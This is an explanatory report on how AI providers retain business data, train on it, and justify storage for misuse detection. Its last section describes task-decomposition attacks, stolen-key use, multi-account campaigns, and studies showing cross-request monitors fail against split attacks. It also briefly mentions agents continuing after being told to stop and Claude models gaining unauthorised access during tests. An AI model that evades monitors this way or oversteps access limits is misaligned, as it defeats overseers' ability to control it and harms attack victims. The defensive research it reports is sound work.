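Whether Private Retention or Safety Retention is worse depends on the customer's objection. A chip designer that wants no outside copy of its designs would be worse off under Private Retention, which can store unflagged work. A law firm worried about strangers reading client files might prefer Private Retention, because under Safety Retention a false alarm exposes a file to OpenAI's staff. Hospitals that have signed OpenAI's healthcare addendum can keep sending patient records under either arrangement, though only through some interfaces. Image generation, speech and embeddings (numerical versions of text used to search documents) can run under ZDR, but OpenAI does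 not list them as eligible under Private Retention or Safety Retention.

These clauses reserve rights that allow OpenAI to depart from its public statement of intent. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presented PSP in August as the way to keep offering ZDR, and promised customers time to plan ahead. A software company with 400 customer contracts to amend would have to finish within the notice period or move to another model. It would benefit from negotiating a fixed notice period before building a product on ZDR.

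Anthropic's *Covered Models* publicly lists the models that require data retention and applies the rule to every customer by default, with a temporary exemption that the company may withdraw. OpenAI instead notifies customers individually, so outsiders can't tell how often it has used its clauses, if at all.

### Anthropic's zero for its other models

Anthropic offers ordinary ZDR for Claude models outside the covered list. The default retention for these models without ZDR is unclear. Anthropic tells developers that, except for covered models, it does not retain conversation content by default, but its settings page labels the standard option "30-day retention". The statement to developers appears in a passage about what individual features store, so it may not apply to safety logs. For a customer without a ZDR agreement, 30 days is the safer assumption.

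Flagged content is the largest gap in Anthropic's ZDR. If an automated safety system flags a chat or session, the company may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, even if no person has confirmed the suspicion. Under ordinary ZDR, OpenAI keeps flagged images but no flagged text, and receives only a limited signal about the type of activity.

The number of sessions held this way depends on how often the classifiers raise an alarm:

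sessions held = sessions per day × share flagged × days kept

Suppose a bank runs 5,000 sessions a day and the classifiers wrongly flag one in 10,000. If Anthropic kept every flagged session for the full two years, it would eventually hold 5,000 × 0.0001 × 730 = 365 of them. The bank could probably accept that. A security firm that studies malicious software would have many more sessions flagged, probably including its most sensitive work.

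Under ZDR, Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. These results are metadata, so they should not contain the bank's text, but they record how the classifiers labelled it.

Hospitals can use Anthropic's HIPAA-ready service without ZDR. The service permits storage with safeguards such as encryption, access controls and audit logs. Eligible organisations can accept the standard business associate agreement online, and it takes effect immediately. An administrator can't switch it off, so a hospital that also wants features outside the agreement has to create a separate organisation for them.

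### What changes on a cloud platform

A Google Cloud customer with a Master Agreement avoids the ordinary abuse logs for Gemini but has more to turn off before it reaches zero retention. Google stores queries for three days when Gemini uses Grounding with Google Search, and stores prompts, context and output for 30 days when it uses Grounding with Google Maps. Customers can't turn off this storage while using either add-on, though Google offers a different web search for those who need zero retention. Google's Interactions API saves conversations unless the programmer specifies otherwise. The Deep Research agent keeps prompts and search results for seven days, and a customer can delete a session earlier but can't prevent the storage.

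For other companies' models, Google's logging applies to a class it calls "Advanced AI", which includes Claude Fable and Mythos and the four GPT families. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5, or later versions of them, are included only when a customer uses them within Anthropic's programme for approved cybersecurity work. A bank's use of the same Claude model could therefore be logged in its security team's project but not in its lending team's. Both Google and the model's developer run automated tools on the logs, so this clause matters to a customer that chose Google to keep its data away from OpenAI.

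Bedrock enforces zero retention more strictly than the developers do. Under its "none" setting, AWS rejects requests to store an answer through the Responses API and doesn't offer background mode, in which a program collects a slow answer later. OpenAI's background mode writes the response to disk for roughly ten minutes. Bedrock's restrictions can break an application that worked elsewhere, but they also expose a mistake that Anthropic's API would let through.

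Claude on Microsoft Foundry is the least clear case. Anthropic is the data processor there, but a reply on Microsoft's help forum pointed out that Microsoft's documentation doesn't clearly describe what Anthropic keeps. Anthropic leaves Foundry off its list of services that ZDR covers, but its article on covered models implies that an Azure subscription can have ZDR. A buyer will therefore have to get the retention terms in writing.

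Organisations that handle health data may need to choose a different platform. Anthropic does not offer its HIPAA-ready service on Claude Platform on AWS, its own platform sold through Amazon. A hospital that wants Claude through Amazon must therefore consider Bedrock and Amazon's compliance terms.

### What ZDR leaves out

Most of the exceptions involve features that store files or conversations. OpenAI keeps uploaded files, saved conversations, batches of queued requests and the data used to customise a model until the customer deletes them. It removes vector stores, which are collections of documents prepared for searching, from its servers 30 days after the customer asks for deletion, and keeps them indefinitely if the customer never asks. Anthropic keeps batches for 29 days. Its Managed Agents service, which runs agents on the customer's behalf, keeps session transcripts until the customer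 deletes them.

Companies disagree on what temporary storage zero data retention (ZDR) allows. Under ZDR, OpenAI lets a cache stay in storage on its machines for up to 24 hours, and on GPT-5.5 a request to keep the cache only in memory returns an error. Anthropic keeps its prompt cache in memory and counts it as compatible with ZDR. But it excludes a feature called message threads, which also stays in memory, encrypted, for at most an hour after last use, presumably because a thread contains the conversation itself, while a cache holds numbers calculated from it. Anthropic warned in an earlier version of its ZDR article that caching might override the zero-retention controls, but it now lists caching as fully eligible.

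Programmers can overlook a smaller cache, which holds schemas. A schema is a template that names the fields to fill in, and programmers send one when their software needs an answer in a fixed format. Anthropic stores the schema for up to 24 hours after its last use. It warns hospitals against putting patient information in schemas, because they don't get the same protection as prompts. If a bank put a borrower's name in a field label, the name would also lack that protection.

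OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material when they arrive. If the classifier finds a possible match, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review under every retention option it offers. American law requires the company to report apparent abuse material, so no contract can remove this exception. The exception will rarely matter to a bank, but a children's hospital that sends clinical photographs has reason to ask what happens when the classifier wrongly flags one.

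Outside tools have their own terms. Developers often connect them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other software. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's ZDR binds the company that runs the tool. For example, when Claude fetches a web page, the site's publisher may record the address requested.

Providers keep most metadata even under ZDR. OpenAI's ZDR removes "customer content" from the abuse logs, but that term does not include account details, usage statistics or billing records. Anthropic's Activity Feed, part of a service that lets organisations audit their own use, keeps data for six years. ZDR also does not cover the productivity metrics that a company can turn on in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. A competitor could use these metrics to see when a team started working unusually hard, for example, but would learn far less from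 them than from the prompts.

Finally, ZDR covers only certain products. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists it for the API platform. On ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, customers instead choose how long OpenAI keeps their data. Anthropic excludes Claude for Excel and the Console, the website where developers manage their accounts and try out prompts. If a programmer building an application tests a prompt there with a real loan file, ZDR doesn't cover that file. Claude Code needs separate approval when employees use it through an Enterprise plan, and Anthropic limits that arrangement to its direct platform.

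### One agent under ZDR

Suppose the bank builds an agent, a program in which the model carries out several steps by itself. Each morning the agent checks whether a borrower is close to breaching its loan conditions. It reads the loan agreement from file storage, caches it, looks up the borrower's latest accounts in an external register of companies through MCP, and runs a short calculation. The bank has ZDR and uses a model that permits it.

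| Step | Stored with OpenAI | Stored with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The bank uploads the loan agreement | By OpenAI, until the bank deletes it or it expires | By Anthropic, until the bank deletes it or it expires |
| The agent asks a question and the model answers | No prompt or response | No prompt or response; Anthropic keeps classifier results |
| The provider caches the agreement | By OpenAI, on the machine that did the work, up to 24 hours | By Anthropic, in memory, until the cache expires |
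| The agent queries the register | By the register's operator, under its own policy | By the operator, and also by Anthropic under its standard policy |
| The model runs code to calculate the ratios | By OpenAI, until the temporary workspace expires or the bank deletes it | By Anthropic, up to 30 days |
| A classifier wrongly flags the session | A signal about the type of activity, without the text | Inputs and outputs, up to 2 years |

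In ordinary use, the two providers differ most on the register lookup. OpenAI's ZDR covers OpenAI's part of the exchange, so only the operator keeps a copy. Anthropic excludes its MCP connector from ZDR, so Anthropic also keeps a copy, most likely for 30 days.

Two months later, the cache and the calculation are gone, but the loan agreement is still on the provider's servers unless someone has deleted it. The bank would have one such file there for every borrower the agent has checked.

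The bank can avoid most of these copies by changing the design. It can send the agreement inside each request, query the register from its own software, pass the result to the model as text, and do the arithmetic on its own machines. The provider would then hold only metadata, anything its classifiers flag, and the cache, which OpenAI may keep for up to 24 hours. The bank's programmers would have more to build and maintain, and the register's operator would still know which borrowers the bank had looked up.

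## Is business data used to train models?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise not to train their models on paying business customers' prompts and responses unless the customer agrees. For personal accounts, training is often the default. Answering a prompt doesn't change the model, so a loan file submitted by a bank could influence a later model only if the provider saved the file and trained that model on it.

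| Service | Does the provider train on content? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Since 1 March 2023 |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu | Only if the customer opts in | Terms of January 2026 |
| Personal ChatGPT accounts | Yes, unless the user opts out | Opt-out setting since April 2023 |
| Anthropic API, Claude Team and Enterprise | Only with the customer's permission | Terms of 2026 |
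| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, if the user allows it | Since autumn 2025 |
| Google Cloud and the paid Gemini API | Not without the customer's permission | Terms of 2025 |
| Unpaid Gemini API | Yes, for most countries | Terms of 2025 |
| Gemini app on a personal account | Yes, unless the user turns off saved activity | Terms of 2025 |

OpenAI's promise not to train on API customers' data applies only from March 2023. Text sent before then could have been used for training, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users*. In its *Business terms* (2023), dated August of that year, OpenAI agreed not to use customers' content "to develop or improve the Services". The services agreement OpenAI was using in 2025 keeps this ban but lets a customer waive it.

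Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training models on customer content, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Consumers once had similar protection by default. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans if users allowed it, and it gave existing users until early October to choose. It keeps data for up to five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they refuse. It justified the longer period by saying that a model takes 18 to 24 months to develop. The notice to existing users had the training switch already on, so anyone who clicked "Accept" without changing it agreed to training. Anonyome's *Claude privacy*, an article from a company that sells privacy software, calls the training opt-in, which is too favourable to Anthropic.

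Google separates paid from unpaid use of the Gemini API, its interface for programmers. Under its 2025 terms, Google could use prompts and responses from the unpaid service to improve its products, and human reviewers could read them. Google told programmers not to submit confidential information to the unpaid service. It could not use prompts and responses from the paid service to improve its products. Google applied the paid service's data rules to everyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, even on the free tier. Elsewhere, a programmer at a bank who built a prototype with a free key would have let Google train on the bank's text, and could have avoided this by turning on billing.

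### Opt-ins and feedback

A business can choose to let its data be used for training. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes a setting that lets an organisation share its API inputs and outputs from all projects or only selected ones. OpenAI uses this data to study usage, measure model quality and train future models, and has offered some organisations millions of free tokens a day in return. Anthropic has run a similar scheme for Claude Code, the Development Partner Program, which an administrator has to join on the organisation's behalf.

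Feedback is easier to give by accident. MPGone's *Does Anthropic train on your data?* points out that when a user clicks thumbs up or down on one of Claude's answers, Anthropic receives the whole conversation. Anthropic treats this feedback as permission to train. An employee annoyed by a wrong figure in a loan summary could send Anthropic the loan file by clicking thumbs down. OpenAI also treats feedback in the Playground, its website for trying out models, as opting in. A company that relies on the training ban should check whether it can switch these buttons off.

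Fine-tuning does train a model on business data, but at the customer's request. The customer pays the provider to train a private version of a model on the customer's own examples. OpenAI says custom models belong to the customer alone and that it doesn't share them.

An organisation that has agreed to share its data can stop sharing later, but it can't remove its text from a model that has already finished training.

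### Uses that stop short of training

A provider can learn from its customers without training a model on their prompts, most simply through metadata. OpenAI says it uses "system data", which includes metadata, support requests and schemas, to manage and operate its services. A bank's loan-review schema might list forty fields, one for each thing its analysts check. It would contain no borrower's data, but a competitor would find it quite informative.

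The exact contents of the metadata that OpenAI and Anthropic collect from corporate customers are hard to find out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which draws on reporting by The Information. OpenAI says it uses metadata "to better understand how our services are used". Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises data about how customers use its products and does not train models on it. Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy, which ConductAtlas also records, covers cases where the company acts as a data controller, including some of its work providing commercial products. In those cases, Anthropic doesn't need the customer's instructions to process the data.

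Aggregate studies go further, because software has to read the content. In September 2025 Anthropic published an analysis of a million transcripts from its API, which is used mostly by businesses and developers. Claude sorted each transcript by the kind of work involved, and the researchers published only totals. In 77 per cent of the transcripts, the customer handed over a whole task instead of working through it with the model. Anthropic's ban on training doesn't obviously prevent such a study, since counting transcripts isn't training. OpenAI's agreement is stricter. It lets OpenAI use customer content only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, and a study of the economy fits none of these purposes. OpenAI's large study of ChatGPT, also from September 2025, used only consumer chats.

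The terms are less clear about whether a provider may train safety classifiers on business content. A security firm's legitimate work on malicious software would be excellent training material because it looks so much like an attack. Classifiers are models that learn from examples of harmful and harmless requests, so Anthropic's ban on training "models" covers them if read literally. OpenAI may use content to "prevent abuse" but not to improve its services, and training a classifier arguably does both. Its 2023 terms did not list preventing abuse as a permitted use, so its permission is now broader. A customer that cares about this could ask for the contract to mention classifiers.

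Product planning needs very little data. If law firms' share of a provider's revenue rose from 2 per cent to 8 per cent in a year, its managers could conclude from billing records alone that legal software was worth building. OpenAI's agreement would stop its product team from reading the firms' prompts for ideas, but the ban covers only content, which doesn't include invoices.

### The argument that customers pay twice

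In July 2026 the heads of two large technology companies said that businesses were giving their know-how to the AI labs. Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data software to companies and governments. On 1 July he complained on CNBC that the labs overcharge and that customers fear losing their "alpha", an investor's word for an edge over competitors. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued this more carefully on 12 July.

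*The Reverse Information Paradox* (Nadella, 2026) starts from a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer can't judge what a piece of information is worth until the seller reveals it, and by then the buyer has it for free. Nadella argues that AI puts the buyer in the seller's position, because a general model is useful to a company only if the company supplies private knowledge. The customer therefore gives up knowledge as well as money. The most valuable part of that knowledge is what he calls "exhaust": the prompts, the record of which tools an agent used, and above all the corrections people make when the model is wrong.

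Corrections to a model's answers are valuable as training data. If a model misjudges a loan and an experienced analyst fixes the answer, the two versions form a training example that shows what a better answer looks like. A developer would otherwise have to pay an expert to write it. A bank's staff might produce thousands of these examples in a year.

Nadella then claims that learning flows only one way, to the labs. They train on public data and, he says, reserve the right to learn from customers' usage and interaction data, but they restrict distillation (training one model on another's outputs). He argues that value would therefore move over time to whoever owns the means of learning. He wants companies to keep their records and adapted models inside a boundary that nothing crosses without consent, and to use software that lets them switch between models.

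Nadella is right about distillation. A copy of OpenAI's agreement that the government reseller Carahsoft publishes forbids customers from developing AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. But the same kind of agreement also stops OpenAI from using a business customer's content, including prompts and corrections, to improve its services unless the customer opts in. Metadata does flow one way, as Nadella describes, because the provider sees usage across all its customers while each customer sees only its own.

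OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they don't train on enterprise data by default. Neither had answered Karp directly by 11 July, when *Alex Karp is saying what every angry CEO is thinking about AI* (Higgins, 2026) was published. Higgins quoted an unnamed insider at one of the labs who said Karp "does well talking his own book", meaning he was promoting his own investments.

Palantir competes with the labs to be the platform through which organisations use AI, as Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) noted, although it also works with them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that around the time of the interview Palantir and the chipmaker Nvidia extended a product that customers run on their own machines, and that Palantir's shares rose 9 per cent. Palantir then published a nine-point manifesto that includes the line "data retention is your treasure", meaning that customers should keep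 their own data. In a provider's terms, data retention means that the provider keeps the customer's data. The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* concludes that the core claim is reasonable and that the manifesto is also a sales pitch.

Nolan (2026) points out in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* that Microsoft sells the private cloud environments and switching software that Nadella recommends. Microsoft has also invested billions in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was criticising companies that it partly owns. The labs have an equally clear interest in denying the charge. Later that month, Nadella took a softer line on consumer data, saying that people who get a service free might have to give something in exchange, "maybe for your data" (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Warns That Companies Embracing AI Could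 Drive Themselves Out*).

None of this settles whether the charge is true. Nadella's essay doesn't name a case in which a lab trained on a business customer's text in breach of contract, and neither Axios nor Higgins reports one from Karp. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that many security experts suspect the labs have subtler ways to learn from customers, but gives no example of a lab doing so. A lab that broke the promise would risk lawsuits from its best customers. It might also have to delete the model, since the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models built from improperly obtained data, beginning with the photo app Everalbum in 2021.

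The best evidence for Karp's view is what the labs have chosen to sell. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI and a longtime critic of Anthropic, listed Claude Code, Claude Security, Claude Legal and Claude Science as products that entered markets where Anthropic's own customers already did business. The company did enter those markets, but that doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic looked at customers' data. Programming and legal work are obvious markets, and the start-ups in them advertise their success. Platforms can misuse business data, though. In 2022 Amazon promised the European Commission it would stop using independent sellers' non-public data to help its own competing shop.

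There is no public evidence that the labs secretly train on business prompts. They do learn from patterns in how customers use their models, as they partly acknowledge. A bank has little to fear from that, because OpenAI is unlikely to start lending. A company that sells legal software built on Claude has more reason to worry that Anthropic will compete with it, and a better training clause wouldn't help it much.

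### Why a training promise does not settle the retention question

A provider that keeps its promise not to train on business data can still store prompts, which could then be leaked, disclosed under a court order or read by human reviewers. OpenAI acknowledged the difference between training and storage in August 2026, when it wrote that requirements to retain content for safety monitoring conflict with many organisations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve.

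Zero retention protects against training much more than a training ban protects against retention. Developers assemble training data long after the model has answered, so a provider can't train on a prompt it has already deleted. It could still train on whatever it keeps under its exceptions, such as flagged sessions. Deletion also limits the damage if a provider changes its terms, as Anthropic did for consumers in 2025. A new policy could apply to at most a month of old text if the provider deletes everything after 30 days, but if it has kept flagged sessions for two years, the policy could apply to all of those.

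### Personal accounts at work

The bank's training ban doesn't cover employees' personal accounts. If the analyst pastes a loan file into a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI may train on it unless the analyst has opted out. If the analyst uses a personal Claude account with training allowed, Anthropic could keep the file for up to five years. The bank can't delete the file from either account and may never find out that it was uploaded.

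According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Codex, the company's programming agent, has separate controls for training on full environments, meaning the whole workspace in which the agent runs. Changing the training setting in ChatGPT doesn't affect them. A programmer who opted out in ChatGPT and assumed that this covered everything could therefore still be allowing OpenAI to train on an employer's source code.

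Reliable figures on how often this happens are scarce. Cyberhaven, which has a commercial interest in the issue because it sells software for tracking data leaks, reported in 2024 that nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT use at its customers' workplaces went through personal accounts. Many employers have bought business plans since then, so the figure may be out of date. In 2023, Samsung found that engineers had pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT.

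An employer can block the consumer websites on its own network and machines, but not on an employee's phone. It will probably do better by also giving staff an approved tool good enough that they want to use it. That is harder when the strongest model is available on a personal subscription but the employer's legal team has rejected its business terms.

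## Why does detecting misuse need stored data?

Providers that promise not to train on business data still want to keep some of it because they say they need it to detect misuse. A customer, or a thief using a customer's account, might use the model to help break into computers or develop a weapon. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) argues that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a provider that analyses each exchange separately and then discards it will miss some. Anthropic used this argument to justify the 30-day rule for its strongest models. OpenAI also says it needs some context over time to detect risks, though not access to sensitive customer data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

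There is good evidence that some misuse can be seen only across many requests. There is less evidence that detecting it requires the text of those requests as well as their metadata, and hardly any evidence that a provider needs to keep the text for 30 days.

### What a check on one request covers

For customers with zero retention, providers have relied on a classifier that examines each prompt and its response separately and then discards them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains.

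The check can cover more than the newest message, because models are stateless and a program that carries on a conversation usually sends the earlier part again with each request. If an agent has been working for an hour, its latest request may contain most of that hour's work. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a monitor of this kind on agents attempting hacking exercises. When the whole attack took place in one context (the text the model has in front of it), the monitor identified essentially every attack, but it also wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of harmless sessions.

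The check has access only to the current conversation, so it cannot connect a request with one from yesterday or from another account, or distinguish a customer's first suspicious prompt from the fiftieth. This matters because many requests are ambiguous. For example, system administrators and people planning to break into a server both routinely ask which services are running on it.

### Misuse that spans many requests

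The simplest way to hide a harmful task is to split it into steps that look innocent. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of a man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A provider that refused such questions would also turn away many hunters with legitimate reasons to ask them.

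The same researchers measured how well a classifier detects harmful tasks that have been split up. They wrote biology questions that well-guarded models refuse, had a weaker model break them into smaller questions, and tested whether a standard safety classifier could tell these from harmless ones. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored 0.60. Training it on examples of this exact attack raised the score to 0.76, which is still poor.

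Stolen credentials are a different problem, because the customer has done nothing wrong. An API key is a password for programs, and whoever has it can send requests in the owner's name. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group who took a key from a company they had broken into and used it for roughly three weeks to attack others. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, with the activist's requests mixed in with those of the keys' owners. Stolen keys are the best argument for monitoring customers that would never misuse a model themselves, because even if a provider has vetted a bank and approved it for zero retention, a thief with the bank's key gets the same privacy.

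Attackers also coordinate accounts. Anthropic attributes its largest such case to Alibaba, which it accuses of copying Claude's reasoning to train its own models. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 850 per account. A programmer running several agents might send as many.

The last case involves no attacker. OpenAI's example is an agent that continues after the user has told it to stop. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions agents that exploit a software flaw to get into a database they have no permission to use. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during the company's own tests. A per-request check could catch an agent that continues after being told to stop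 if the instruction is still in the conversation. But agents often hand work to other agents, which start with an empty context and may never receive the instruction.

Cross-request monitoring, the automated analysis of many stored requests together, is meant to cover all these cases. Attackers who expect it can try to make their requests look ordinary or unrelated, and every monitor described below loses accuracy when they succeed.

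### An illustration with numbers

This example uses invented figures to show why a provider would count flags and why counting is not enough. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and every account sends 200 requests. The per-request check flags 5 per cent of a malicious account's requests and 1 per cent of an ordinary account's, and it flags each request independently of the others.

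The provider can't reliably identify attackers from single flags. The malicious accounts produce about 1,000 flagged requests and the ordinary ones about 2 million, so only about one flag in 2,000 comes from an attacker. If the provider banned every account at its first flag, it would lose about 87 per cent of its ordinary customers.

Suppose it waits for seven flags instead. For an account whose requests are flagged at rate p, the chance of reaching seven is

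P(7 or more flags) = 1 − Σ C(200, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(200 − k), summed over k = 0 to 6

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 200.

| | Malicious accounts | Ordinary accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | 100 | 999,900 |
| Average flags in 200 requests | 10 | 2 |
| Chance of seven or more | about 88% | about 0.4% |
| Accounts over the threshold | about 88 | about 4,300 |

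The threshold flags most attackers and less than 1 per cent of ordinary customers. Yet only about 2 per cent of the flagged accounts are malicious, because ordinary accounts outnumber malicious ones by 10,000 to one, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. The provider can't ban 4,300 innocent customers to stop 88 attackers, so a person or another program has to review what the flagged accounts wrote. If that review correctly identified 95 per cent of the attackers and misidentified 1 per cent of the ordinary customers as attackers, the provider would ban about 83 attackers and 43 ordinary customers, and about two bans in three would be correct. Anthropic likewise says that human review of flags still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives.

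A provider could raise the threshold instead. At twelve flags, only about one ordinary account in the million would cross it, along with 30 of the attackers. The provider might well accept that result and never read any of the users' text.

This works only because the example treats requests as independent, and real ones aren't. Suppose one ordinary account in 1,000 belongs to a company whose software sends nearly the same harmless prompt every time, and something in the wording triggers the check on all 200 of its requests. No threshold removes those 1,000 accounts, and at twelve flags the 30 attackers are again about 3 per cent of the flagged accounts. Anyone who read two of the prompts would see the mistake at once. The 88 per cent detection rate also no longer holds if attackers' suspicious requests come in bursts, because some malicious accounts then collect dozens of flags and others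 none. And a campaign that spreads its 200 requests over twenty accounts averages half a flag per account, so it almost never reaches seven on any of them.

The counting in this example uses only metadata. The provider could delete every prompt immediately and keep a tally, and Anthropic already keeps classifier results under its ordinary zero-retention terms. Deciding which flagged accounts are malicious requires the text of prompts, but only from those accounts. The provider doesn't know in advance which accounts will be flagged, so by the time an account gets its seventh flag, the first six prompts are gone unless the provider saved them.

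### How Anthropic found its best-known cases

Anthropic relied on two real cases when it introduced the 30-day rule. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* cites an espionage campaign and a data extortion campaign as patterns that "only surface when our safeguards classifiers can zoom out" across many requests. Anthropic had already described the extortion in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) and the espionage in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A third case, from its September 2026 report, came after the rule.

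| Case | When | Scale | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion by a cybercriminal | Disclosed August 2025 | At least 17 organisations in a month; ransom notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000 | Not stated |
| Espionage by a Chinese state-sponsored group | Detected mid-September 2025, disclosed November 2025 | About 30 targets, a handful of successful intrusions | The "sustained nature of the attack" triggered detection |
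| Espionage by Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha | Disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, disclosed September 2026 | About 50 targets, at least three of them breached | Not stated |

The 2025 espionage case fits the argument best. The attackers built a system that split each intrusion into small technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate on its own, and gave them to separate Claude agents. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and, at the peak, made thousands of requests, with several operations per second.

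That pace is a clue found in metadata, since timestamps alone would show that no human was typing. Anthropic does not explain exactly what led it to detect the operation, so the text may not have been used until afterwards. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out how far the operation extended and notified the affected organisations. That would have been much harder without the text, because request counts don't identify the victims.

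The extortion case supports the argument less well than Anthropic implies. The criminal used Claude Code with an instruction file that supplied context for every interaction. The file contained a cover story about authorised security testing, but also detailed attack methods and rules for choosing targets, so a check on a single request had plenty of evidence to examine. After banning the accounts, Anthropic began developing a classifier for this kind of activity and another detection method to catch similar behaviour in its standard process. This suggests that the existing classifiers were not good enough, which is a different problem from a lack of stored data.

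In the case of the 50 organisations, a lead agent divided the work among many others running in parallel. The operators saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, and some agents kept collecting material while the operators were away. The operators took student data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Pogorelec presents the case as an example of misuse that checks on individual requests miss. It shows that misuse can run across sessions, but it is unknown whether Anthropic needed to compare sessions to notice it.

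Where Anthropic does explain how an investigation began, the first clue often came from somewhere else. A research group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner tipped it off about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic used public reporting to find North Koreans who had obtained remote jobs under false identities, and then found more through intelligence that other organisations shared. To find accounts that copy its models, it looks for irregular activity in metadata and runs classifiers built for the purpose.

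Tips about misuse are a good reason to store data, though providers seldom stress it. If a victim or journalist names an account, a provider with a month of records can check what the account did during that month. Without records, the provider can only monitor what the account does next, and an attacker who has finished may never return.

All of this comes from a company with an interest in showing that its monitoring works. In July 2026 Microsoft published its own account of a method that a Russian espionage group, which Anthropic had also tracked, used to attack hotel guests. Microsoft's account confirms the attacks but doesn't show what role stored prompts played in finding them. A tally of cases by what first drew attention to them (a single request, a pattern in metadata, a comparison of stored text, or a tip) would be better evidence than any one story.

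### What independent researchers found

Several groups have tested cross-request detection without access to a provider's logs. They mostly agree that it works better than checking requests one at a time but is far from reliable.

Brown and colleagues (2025) simulated users who had each sent between 10 and 400 prompts. For each user, they kept only the prompts that a classifier rated most harmful, up to 30, and had a language model judge this short list. AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a fairly capable model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small safety classifier, so the short list helps mainly when the judge can reason about it. False alarms still rose sharply against attackers who adapted. The method also assumes that the provider can tell which prompts come from the same person.

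In the 2026 study, Brown and colleagues dropped that assumption and built an attack that used several accounts. At modest false-alarm rates, the ordinary monitor caught it about a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks. Their own monitor scores how suspicious each new request is, converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from all other users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. This monitor caught the divided attacks about 30 per cent earlier than the ordinary one did, and added almost no delay for 99 per cent of traffic.

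The advantage shrank as the researchers added more ordinary traffic. They tested with 10 and 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A provider's real ratio is probably closer to the 10,000 to one in the illustration above, though nobody outside the provider knows it. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) now provides a shared benchmark with 26 types of attack and a set of 12 scenarios in which no single session reveals the attack.

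Ordinary people also coordinate, so their activity is not independent in practice. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, looked for groups of accounts jointly copying a model, using about a million real chat messages as background. Students with the same homework ask the same questions, and a company's scripts send the same templates from several accounts. Alarm thresholds set on early weeks produced false alarms in 12 per cent of later weeks, instead of the intended 1 per cent. Harmless groups testing a model on a standard set of maths problems triggered the alarm about as often as real copying did.

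A better-calibrated version caught simple copying campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, but colluding accounts made up at least 14 per cent of all accounts in those tests. When the share was 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no detector that was sensitive without raising too many false alarms. Fifty colluders among 100,000 accounts would be only 0.05 per cent. Metadata helped greatly. If another clue had already exposed 30 per cent of a campaign's accounts, comparing their queries with everyone else's recovered nearly all the rest, although the test conditions were favourable.

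The most pessimistic result comes from Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They divided 91 harmful programming tasks into steps and collected 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of code. A monitor was allowed to block at most 1 per cent of these honest requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated ones. All ten monitors tested either let the attacks through or exceeded these limits. On types of task that were new to the monitors, those that stayed within the limits let at least 99 per cent of attacks succeed at the first attempt and all of them by the second.

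One defence that failed was *TwinGate* (2026), by Sun, Li and colleagues, which shares two authors with the new study. Its designers had reported that it substantially outperformed other methods, but it blocked nothing when kept within the limits on false blocks.

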